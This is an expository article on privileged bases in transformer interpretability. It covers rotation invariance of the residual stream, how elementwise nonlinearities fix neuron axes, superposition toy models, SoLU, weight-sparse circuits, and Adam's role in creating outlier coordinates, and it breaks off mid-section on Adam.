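# Privileged bases: when interpretability and alignment methods assume that meaning lies along coordinate axes

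## What a privileged basis is

A neural network computes with lists of numbers. Each layer of a language model turns one list into another, and later layers work only from these intermediate lists, called activations. Interpretability research examines activations to find out what a network computes. Some alignment methods change them, or the weights that produce them, to change the network's behavior. Much of this work treats each number separately. A researcher might record which texts make the 1,392nd number large, set that number to zero, or round it. This makes sense only if the 1,392nd number has a meaning of its own, rather than being an arbitrary part of information spread over the whole list. Whether it does depends on the part of the network. Parts where individual numbers have their own meaning are said to have a "privileged basis".

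### Vectors, bases and rotations

A list of d numbers is a vector, an arrow in a space of d dimensions. A basis is the set of coordinate axes in which someone writes the vector down. The arrow does not depend on the axes, but the numbers do: an arrow with coordinates (1, 1) has coordinates (1.41, 0) on axes turned by 45 degrees. A rotation here means a change to another set of perpendicular axes that keeps all lengths and angles. In formulas it is an orthogonal matrix R, a square matrix whose transpose is its inverse, so that RᵀR = I. (This includes mirror images, which make no difference to the argument.)

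A privileged basis is one that the architecture or training process treats differently from a random rotation of it. A direction is axis-aligned if it lies along, or nearly along, one coordinate axis.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a communication channel between layers and calls it the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table. Every layer then reads from the stream by multiplying it with a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back through another matrix. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each entry of the vector is a residual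 coordinate.

Each layer is either an attention layer or an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention layer moves information between tokens. It has several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, which are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the other token's value the head copies. An MLP layer works on each token separately. It projects the stream to a wider vector, typically four times as wide, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back to the width of the stream in a step called the down projection. Here, a neuron is one entry of the wider vector after the nonlinearity and before the down projection.

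Papers do not always distinguish a model's neuron activations from its MLP outputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work on tracing computations through a model used the MLP's output, after the down projection, as its baseline for what neurons can do. The entries of that output are coordinates of a vector about to be added to the residual stream, so the case for treating their basis as privileged is quite different from the case for the neuron activations before the down projection.

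### Why the residual stream can turn freely

Take any matrix A that reads from the residual stream and any matrix B that writes to it. Write N for the normalization step that brings the stream to a standard length before each layer, and σ for whatever happens inside the layer, whether attention or MLP. With E for the embedding matrix and U for the matrix that turns the final stream into scores for the next token, the whole model is:

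start: x = E·token

each layer: x → x + B σ(A N(x))

end: scores = U N(x)

For any rotation R, replacing E with RE, every B with RB, every A with ARᵀ, and U with URᵀ gives a new model that computes exactly the same function. Everything that writes to the stream gets R, and everything that reads from it gets the inverse of R. If the old stream is x at some point and the new one is Rx, then a normalization that only divides by the length gives N(Rx) = R N(x), because a rotation does not change a vector's length. The reading matrix then yields ARᵀR N(x) = A N(x), which is what the old layer received. The layer therefore computes the same result as before, and the writing matrix adds it to the stream in rotated form. The new stream is again R times the old one, so the argument repeats for each layer until URᵀ undoes the rotation at the end.

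*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) states this as a theorem and names it computational invariance. If a layer adds a constant vector to its output, that vector must be rotated too. The argument does not require the nonlinear parts of the model to commute with rotations, because their inputs are never rotated.

The versions of normalization in common use do not quite meet the condition on normalization. RMSNorm, the standard choice in recent models, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which meets the condition, but it usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, which depends on the axes. These factors form a diagonal matrix next to A, so one can multiply them into A beforehand. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models in 4-bit arithmetic, does this before it rotates anything. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average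 of all coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this subtraction distinguishes the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1), from every other. That direction is as far from the coordinate axes as a direction can be. Ashkboos and colleagues remove the problem by moving the subtraction into the preceding writing matrices and the embedding, which turns a LayerNorm model into an RMSNorm model with the same outputs.

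Without normalization, there would be even more freedom to change the coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this for word embeddings. Applying any invertible matrix M to the embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow changes the coordinates, but the model's output stays the same. Normalization restricts M to rotations, because other matrices change lengths.

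The identity also holds on real hardware. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a language model with a normalization that has no mean subtraction and a single scale for all coordinates, then multiplied random rotations into its weights. The rotations changed its test loss of about 3.02 nats only slightly, far less than retraining from a different random start does. SliceGPT uses the same freedom to shrink models. It chooses R so that the new axes follow the directions in which activations vary most, then deletes the new axes along which they vary least. Ashkboos and colleagues removed up to 25 percent of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B this way and kept 99 percent of its performance on a set of standard tasks.

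### Why an elementwise nonlinearity fixes the axes

The same manoeuvre fails inside an MLP. ReLU, the simplest of the usual nonlinearities, acts on each coordinate separately, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. It sends the vector (1, −1) to (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated clockwise by 45 degrees, it becomes (0, −1.41), which ReLU sends to (0, 0). No matrix applied afterwards can recover the lost information. Applying ReLU first and then rotating gives (0.71, −0.71) instead. Because the order matters, no later matrix can cancel the effect of a rotation applied before the nonlinearity.

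*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out, for several activation functions, which invertible matrices can be applied before the function with the same effect as applying some matrix after it. If the activation function is the identity, every invertible matrix qualifies. For ReLU, the matrix can only reorder the neurons and rescale each one by a positive factor, and for the sigmoid function it can only reorder them. The paper also proves a converse, which lets one recover the coordinate axes from ReLU alone: if all of ReLU's permitted matrices map a finite set of rays from the origin onto itself, then every ray in that set lies along a coordinate axis.

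In one experiment, researchers transformed the weights going into one layer of a small, trained image classifier. They froze everything up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs to see whether they could recover the lost accuracy. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

Most recent language models use gated MLPs, which compute two vectors from the stream, pass one of them through a nonlinearity, and multiply the two entry by entry. *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) gives two reasons why a rotation cannot pass through such a layer. The nonlinearity acts on single entries while the rotation mixes them, and the entrywise product of two rotated vectors is not the rotated product. The remaining freedom is to rescale each neuron, which *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) writes as multiplying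 neuron j's ungated input weights by a number c and its output weights by 1/c. Since c can be negative, even the sign of a gated neuron's activation is a convention. The neurons' identities are fixed except for the order in which they are listed.

### Inside the attention heads

Attention heads fall between these extremes. A head only takes weighted sums of value vectors, and rotating the vectors before summing gives the same result as rotating the sum. One can therefore rotate a head's values and undo the rotation in its output matrix without changing the model's output, however the model encodes positions. The rotation has to stay within one head. Bento and Seabra note that when several query heads share one set of keys and values, they must also share the rotation.

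The 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues lists queries and keys as having no privileged basis, which was right for the models they studied because queries and keys are used only in a dot product. Most current models, however, use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) explains that the encoding splits each query and key into chunks of two coordinates and rotates each chunk at its own speed, from one radian per token for the fastest to a tiny fraction of that for the slowest. The dot product then depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

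A change of basis in the queries and keys can leave attention scores unchanged only if it commutes with all the rotations that rotary encoding applies. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, for all but a negligible set of weights, the permitted changes are a rotation and a rescaling within each pair of coordinates. For a head with 128 dimensions, an arbitrary invertible matrix has 16,384 adjustable numbers, while rotary encoding leaves 128, two for each pair. The encoding therefore singles out 64 planes, but neither axis within a plane is special, so a researcher who reads a single coordinate of a query is still reading an arbitrary number.

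The table below also includes the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as axes. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, together with its activation, is a latent. The SAE applies its own elementwise nonlinearity to the latents, and its training favours solutions in which few of them are active at a time.

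| Place | What singles out the axes | Changes of coordinates that leave the function the same |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Nothing in the architecture, once neighbouring weights absorb the normalization's scales and mean subtraction | Any rotation, the same one for all layers |
| MLP hidden layer (neurons) | The elementwise nonlinearity; in gated layers also the entrywise product | Reordering; with ReLU or gating, also rescaling single neurons |
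| MLP output | Nothing; it is a vector in the residual stream's space | The residual stream's rotation |
| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | Pairs of coordinates have a special status, single coordinates do not | A turn and a rescaling within each pair |
| Values | Nothing within a head | Any invertible matrix within the head, which the output matrix undoes |
| SAE latents | The SAE's own elementwise nonlinearity and its training for sparsity | Reordering |

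### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is in French" or "the subject is plural". This definition is loose, and in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues consider three candidate definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes a mixture of "cat" and "car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network has found but people have not. They tentatively settle on the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

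They also assume, as most of the field does, that a feature corresponds to a direction. A vector that contains several features is then the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The directions don't have to lie along the coordinate axes, or even be perpendicular to each other.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one of them is present, with strength 1, measuring along either of the other directions gives −0.5 instead of 0. This interference does little harm when features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together. In high-dimensional spaces, the directions can be much closer to perpendicular than in a plane, because the number of almost perpendicular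 directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one. Superposition is a common explanation for polysemantic neurons, because when a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. In a gated layer, whose activations take both signs, two features could lie along the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the layer has as many dimensions as features. A rotation could align each feature with its own neuron, which no rotation can do for features in superposition. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons, as in the residual stream, which has no neurons.

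### Three claims that share one name

Researchers use the term "privileged basis" to make three different claims. The architectural claim is that the surrounding weights cannot cancel a rotation of the layer's activations. The statistical claim is that activations are distributed differently along the axes than along random directions. The claim about meaning is that features lie along the axes, so single coordinates are the right units to interpret. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) ties the term to architecture that encourages features to align with the axes, which combines the architectural claim with an expectation about meaning. "Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" (2023) infers a privileged basis from the distribution of the activations.

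Each claim needs different evidence. Algebra settles the architectural claim, as shown above. To test the statistical claim, a researcher rotates recorded activations at random and checks whether some measure of their distribution changes. To test the claim about meaning, a researcher has to study what coordinates respond to and what happens when they are altered, and do the same for other directions as a comparison.

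An architecture that singles out the axes does not guarantee unusual statistics along them. If every neuron in a ReLU layer has a positive bias large enough to keep its input from falling below zero, ReLU changes nothing, and the activations can spread evenly in all directions around their mean. Real layers do set some negative inputs to zero, so their activations distinguish the axes to some extent. No coordinate is negative after a ReLU, and a random rotation destroys that pattern. But the pattern is present whether or not any neuron has an intelligible meaning.

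Coordinates can also have unusual statistics even when the architecture favors none of them. In the residual stream of trained models, a few coordinates take far larger values than the rest, though we can infer little from a coordinate's size about what it represents. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found such coordinates even in models whose normalization treated all directions alike, and they suspect that the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training, is the cause.

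Interpretability work often infers meaning from architecture, but *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that a privileged basis "doesn't guarantee that features will be basis-aligned". The paper calls it a minimal condition for the question of whether features align with the basis to make sense. An elementwise nonlinearity gives features a reason to align with neurons, while superposition works against alignment, and the architecture does not determine which prevails. The framework paper had earlier given good reasons for optimism about interpreting MLP neurons, including the activation function and the width of the layer. It nevertheless reported that the neurons were hard to interpret in practice, except for some near the start of the model that responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

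There is some direct evidence that meaning in the residual stream does not follow the coordinate axes. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared small transformers that had learned the same task from different random starts. If training had tied each feature to a residual coordinate, the models' internal coordinates should have differed in little more than their order. Instead, they differed by what looked like a random rotation, and fitting one rotation for each pair of models was enough to transfer SAE dictionaries from one model to the other. The largest model compared has 70 million parameters, so the result may not hold at the scale of current systems.

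## How activation functions align features with neurons, and superposition does the opposite

An elementwise nonlinearity fixes the coordinate axes of an MLP layer and pushes training toward putting each feature on its own axis. Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons and carries two features, A and B, whose strengths are zero or positive. If each feature has its own neuron, ReLU leaves the activations unchanged, and the next layer can recover both strengths.

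The features could instead lie on the diagonals, with A along (0.71, 0.71) and B along (0.71, −0.71). These directions are also perpendicular, so the next layer could separate the features perfectly without the ReLU, but the ReLU prevents this. When B is present alone with strength 2, the neurons receive (1.41, −1.41), and ReLU sets the negative number to zero, leaving (1.41, 0). When A and B are both present with strength 1, the neurons receive (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Both cases produce the same output, so no later layer can tell them apart.

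Mixing features can require larger activations even if the threshold never cuts anything off. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) studies neurons whose activations cannot be negative and defines their energy as the average squared activation. To avoid going below zero, a neuron must add a constant to whatever it carries, and a mixture needs a larger constant. For example, suppose two independent quantities are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. A neuron that carries one of them needs a constant of 1 and has an average squared activation of 1.33. A neuron that carries their sum divided by √2, which has the same variance, needs a constant of 1.41 because that value can fall to −1.41. Its average squared activation is 2.33. The paper proves that in a simple linear setting the representation with the least energy has at most one factor on each neuron, and its simulations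 show the same tendency in deeper networks. The argument applies to a language model only to the extent that its training penalizes large activations.

### When sharing pays off

Both arguments assume that there are enough neurons for all the features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues studied what happens when there are too few, using networks small enough to examine completely. Their first model squeezes n features into m hidden dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

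compress: h = Wx

recover: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

loss: the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The input x is synthetic, so the features are known in advance. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i adds to the loss. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i.

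The smallest case, with two equally important features and one hidden dimension, can be worked out by hand. Each feature is present with probability p = 1 − S. One solution stores only the first feature and always outputs the average value for the second, for an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. The other stores the features in opposite directions, W = (1, −1), so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is present, the sign of h shows which, the output ReLU sets the other to zero, and both values are recovered exactly. If both are present, which happens with probability p², they partly cancel, and each output is wrong by the smaller of the two strengths. The expected loss is p²/3. Sharing the dimension therefore gives the lower loss when p is below 4/7, or about 57 percent. At p = 0.1, its loss is about a ninth of the other solution's.

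With more dimensions, the output ReLU has the same effect. For inputs that contain a single feature at strength 1, the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second measures interference, and it includes an overlap Wⱼ·Wᵢ only if it is still positive after the bias is added. Negative overlaps add nothing to the loss, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive ones. Without the output ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss, so a linear network never represents more features than it has dimensions and keeps only the m most important.

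When Elhage and colleagues trained the ReLU version with five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When all features were always present, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. The changes are abrupt. With two features and one dimension, the best solution jumps between ignoring a feature, having it share the dimension and giving it the whole dimension as sparsity and relative importance vary. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a qualitatively similar diagram of these regimes for a different toy model.

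### From dedicated neurons to shared ones

The hidden layer of this first model is linear, so its axes are arbitrary, like those of the residual stream. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden layer its own nonlinearity, h = ReLU(Wx). They used ten features and five neurons, and made each feature three quarters as important as the one before. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

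| Probability that a feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Neurons with several | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| About 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Neurons start to switch from monosemantic to polysemantic when features are present about half the time, and the switch is complete when features are present less than a tenth of the time. In between, both kinds of neuron coexist, and when features are present between 0.2 and 0.5 of the time, the three most important features keep their own neurons. Even features that share neurons align with the axes to some degree, because each uses a small set of neurons rather than an arbitrary direction. In the last row of the table, every feature corresponds to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly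 ten pairs.

A weakness of this model is that copying inputs to outputs requires no nonlinearity in the hidden layer. If the hidden layer has a bias, training makes it large enough to keep the neurons positive, so ReLU has no effect. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a third model to compute the absolute value of each feature, with inputs between −1 and 1. ReLU neurons can do this exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but each feature needs two neurons, so the model's 40 neurons could handle only 20 of its 100 features this way.

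All neurons in this model were monosemantic when features were present at least 30 percent of the time. At 10 percent, a few were slightly polysemantic. At 3 percent, a few were highly polysemantic, and at 0.1 percent, all were. The networks still computed approximate absolute values, so superposition can support computation as well as storage.

In one arrangement found in these networks, a neuron has input weights of 2 and −½ for two features and output weights of ½ and 2. If the first feature is present at strength 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to the first output but a spurious 4 to the second. If the second feature is present at −1, the activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to the second output and only a spurious ¼ to the first. Nearly all the interference is therefore from the first feature to the second output. Another neuron subtracts from the second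 output whenever the first feature is present, and the output ReLU sets the negative result to zero.

Many neurons in the third model had one feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Their strongest activations nearly all came from the main feature, and the other features were visible only at lower activations. A researcher who looks only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most would think it was monosemantic.

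The sparsity at which neurons become polysemantic differs even between these two toy models, so neither figure can be applied to a language model. But the features of language are probably much rarer than those in the toy data. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have learned facts about people with only a modest public presence, whose names must occur in fewer than one in a million tokens. Superposition is therefore plausible in real MLP layers, but researchers still dispute how much of it occurs there.

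### Sharing without a shortage

Features can also end up on the same neuron by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that this can happen even when a network has enough neurons for every feature, which it calls incidental polysemanticity. Its toy model is similar to the first one above, but is trained with an added penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. The penalty privileges the axes because the vector (1, 0) has a sum of 1, while the equally long (0.71, 0.71) has a sum of about 1.4.

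At the start of training, each feature has small random weights to all neurons. Reducing the reconstruction error makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until each feature is left with one neuron, usually the one to which it had the largest weight at the start. Two features can end up on the same neuron. If their weights have the same sign, each feature triggers the other's output, and training moves one of them to another neuron. If the signs are opposite, each feature pushes the other's output below zero, which the output ReLU sets to zero, so training doesn't separate them.

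With n features and m neurons, the probability that two features start with their largest weight on the same neuron is 1/m, and half of these pairs have opposite signs. There are about n²/2 pairs, so we expect about n²/(4m) shared neurons. For 256 features, this is 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256, and still 4 in a layer of 4,096. Training runs across this range agreed with the estimate. But the training inputs contained only one feature at a time, so opposite-signed features on one neuron never caused an error. If features sometimes occurred together, sharing a neuron would cause errors that training could reduce by separating them.

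A penalty of the same kind removes superposition from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, but raises their loss. Such a penalty can therefore prevent one cause of polysemantic neurons while producing another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that listing what a neuron responds to cannot show which cause is responsible. To establish superposition, a researcher has to show that the features' directions are not perpendicular and that the features can still be recovered from the activations. Recovering more features than the layer has neurons would be even stronger evidence.

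### Moving the activation function's axes

In an ordinary network, the activation function works along the same axes in which the programmer writes down the vectors. If activations cluster along these axes, the activation function may be the cause, but so may the optimizer, the initial weights or the format of the outputs. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated these possibilities by building a version of the tanh function whose axes can point anywhere. Ordinary tanh squeezes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. For perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, bₙ, the modified function is

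σ(x) = Σᵢ tanh(x·bᵢ) bᵢ

If the vectors bᵢ are the standard axes, the function is ordinary tanh. If they are a rotated set, it squeezes activations along the rotated axes instead of the standard ones. Bird also used versions with fewer or more directions, spread as evenly as possible.

To measure alignment, Bird picks two of the directions bᵢ and rotates a pointer through a full circle in the plane they span. At each angle, the method measures the fraction of recorded activation vectors that lie within a cone around the pointer, typically about 26 degrees to each side. If activations cluster along the chosen directions, this fraction rises and falls regularly, peaking every 90 degrees when the directions are perpendicular. It stays constant if activations are spread evenly. Bird repeats the measurement for every pair of directions.

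Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on handwritten digits and small photographs. The counts showed no regular peaks before training, but afterward they had clear peaks that matched the axes of the activation function. In one network with ten hidden dimensions, Bird found no signal along random directions. The same measurement along the standard axes gave one small peak, which did not line up with those axes.

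The experiment is evidence of causation because Bird chose the axes of the activation function and the clusters formed around them. If the data or the standard coordinates had caused the alignment, it would not have followed the rotated axes. Bird also removed the other likely influences. The optimizer and the initial weights treated all directions alike, and there was no normalization. The task was reconstruction rather than classification because a classifier's output has one coordinate per class, which may impose its own axes. In the main experiments, no activation function came before the measured layer, so the clusters had to come from the learned weights.

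A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025), compared ordinary tanh with a version that has no preferred axes, which applies tanh to the vector's length and leaves its direction unchanged. The two functions give the same output for vectors along the standard axes and differ only for vectors between them. Representations tended to collapse into separate clusters with ordinary tanh but stayed continuous with the symmetric version. In preliminary results, clustering was associated with higher reconstruction error.

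Bird's results are more about how activations are distributed than what they mean. In some networks, activations clustered as far as possible from the special directions instead of along them, notably in small networks whose activation function had one more special direction than the layer had dimensions. So an activation function's axes can organize the activations without each axis representing a feature. Bird did find individual directions that seemed to respond to sky and water, to vehicles or to eyes, but picked these examples by hand, interpreted them subjectively, and did not conclude that the whole layer works this way.

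### SoLU, an activation function built for alignment

If activation functions cause alignment, a different function might produce more of it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this in language models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each input by its share in a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives larger numbers exponentially larger shares:

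SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The SoLU activation function, x · softmax(x), maps (4, 0, 0, 0) to approximately the same vector. The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length but becomes (½, ½, ½, ½), which is a quarter as long. SoLU therefore shrinks a feature spread over many neurons but leaves a feature on a single neuron almost unchanged.

SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding a LayerNorm after it. Evaluators then spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at the texts that activated it most, without knowing which model it came from. A neuron counted as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 percent of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary versions and about 60 percent in the versions with SoLU and the extra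 LayerNorm. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33 to 42 percent. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so part of the gain came from the normalization.

The extra LayerNorm may also have undone some of SoLU's intended effect. When SoLU shrinks a spread-out feature, LayerNorm can enlarge it again by rescaling the whole vector before it reaches the next layer. LayerNorm also cancels the softmax's division of every entry by the same number, so the combination is equivalent to LayerNorm applied to x · exp(x). Elhage and colleagues suspected that features in superposition survived in small activations, where they were harder to notice than before.

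They later became more pessimistic about their measure too. The strongest activations show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it is strongly active, and further experiments made them doubt that this is good evidence about its weaker activations. The absolute-value model above shows how a neuron can pass such a test and still carry several features. The SoLU experiment shows that architecture affects how easily people can find an interpretation for a neuron, but it does not show that 60 percent of the neurons were monosemantic.

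### Sparse weights

More recently, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training update, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. They also limited activations to about one nonzero value in four at the points where components read and write.

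When most weights are zero, a neuron can read from and write to only a few residual coordinates, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them. This constraint also privileges the axes of the residual stream. The architecture would otherwise allow the stream to be rotated freely, but most rotations would turn zeros in the surrounding matrices into nonzero weights.

To test whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they deleted nodes to find the smallest part of the model that could still do it. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one residual coordinate, and they froze each deleted node at its average activation. The resulting circuits had about 16 times fewer connections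 than circuits in ordinary dense models with a similar loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer is positive for both kinds of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from there to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. Some, but not all, of the nodes have a single meaning across all of the training data.

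Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The complete model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

Successful predictions like this support the interpretation of a particular circuit, but they do not show that the method always finds what the model really computes. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results and presents evidence that the extracted circuits can differ from the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues themselves call freezing nodes at their averages an imperfect test of faithfulness. They also report that some concepts remained spread over several nodes that also had other functions, especially in more complex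 tasks, though much less than in dense models.

Evidence on single weights supports the same conclusion. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. At a fixed size, sparser weights made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had simpler circuits and were more capable. Because they do not expect sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones, they also trained a sparse model alongside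 an existing dense one, with learned maps between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark.

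## Why the Adam optimizer makes some residual-stream coordinates special

The invariance argument implies that nothing in the architecture distinguishes one residual coordinate from another. Yet Tim Dettmers, while studying how to run large language models in low precision, found that a few coordinates of trained models take values up to 20 times larger than any of the others. A feature can have a large effect on the stream, but if the axes are arbitrary, its direction should be too, and the effect should be spread thinly over all the coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a vector in a random direction has a component of only about 1/√1280, or 3 percent, of its length along a typical coordinate.

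In 2023, Elhage and colleagues tried to find out what breaks the symmetry. They trained a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates, and counted every value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. A typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 coordinates.

### The kurtosis test

A fixed threshold has to be tuned to each model, so they also used a more general measure, kurtosis. For the entries xᵢ of one token's vector, with mean μ, it is

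kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − μ)²)²

Kurtosis uses a fourth power, which gives extreme values a large weight. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and some papers subtract this 3 and report "excess kurtosis". If one entry is far larger than all the others, the kurtosis is close to the number of entries.

The test relies on a standard way to pick a random direction, which is to draw every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and then rescale the vector. If each feature has a random direction, an activation vector is a weighted sum of such vectors. Sums of independent Gaussian numbers are also Gaussian, so the kurtosis of the activation's coordinates should be about 3, whichever features are present. A higher average over many tokens shows that the features' directions are not random relative to the axes.

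A kurtosis of 3 does not rule out a privileged basis. Each coordinate could carry its own feature and still look Gaussian if the features' strengths were Gaussian, though this is unlikely for features that are usually absent. The test also misses large features that don't lie along an axis. For example, adding 25 to all 1,600 coordinates leaves the kurtosis unchanged, while a change of the same length along one axis, adding 1,000 to a single coordinate, raises it enormously.

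In the 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the recorded activations, it fell to almost exactly 3.

### What the 2023 experiments ruled out

LayerNorm was the first suspected cause, because it depends slightly on the axes. But replacing it with a normalization that treats all directions alike, if anything, made the tails of the distribution heavier.

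The second possible explanation was rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small one's digits. A model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the finished model hardly changed its loss, so its computations did not depend on this separation.

Rounding could still have mattered during training. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from the stream or writes to it. One model used the same rotation everywhere, so all layers worked in one set of axes while the stream used another. The other used a different rotation for every read and write. The kurtosis of both residual streams was almost exactly 3, and both models learned about as well as the ordinary one, so transformers evidently don't need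 special residual coordinates to train well.

In the model with the shared rotation, however, the outliers had only moved to the axes in which the layers' weights are stored. Along those axes, the activations had tails as heavy as in the ordinary model. With independent rotations, the tails were slight even along each layer's own axes, so the outliers became large only when all layers shared the same axes. This is strong evidence that rounding in the stream is not the cause, because the outliers did not appear in the coordinates in which the stream adds its numbers.

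Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, also works along the axes in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues concluded that it was the most likely remaining cause of the special coordinates. They had ruled out other causes but had not trained a model with a different optimizer, and they could not exclude an unidentified mechanism.

### How Adam depends on the axes

Training repeatedly computes the gradient, a vector that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Adam also keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the weight by

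step = −η m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At the first step, after Adam corrects for having started both averages at zero, m is the gradient and √v is its absolute value. If ε is negligible, every weight therefore moves by η regardless of the size of its gradient, and the gradient's sign determines the direction.

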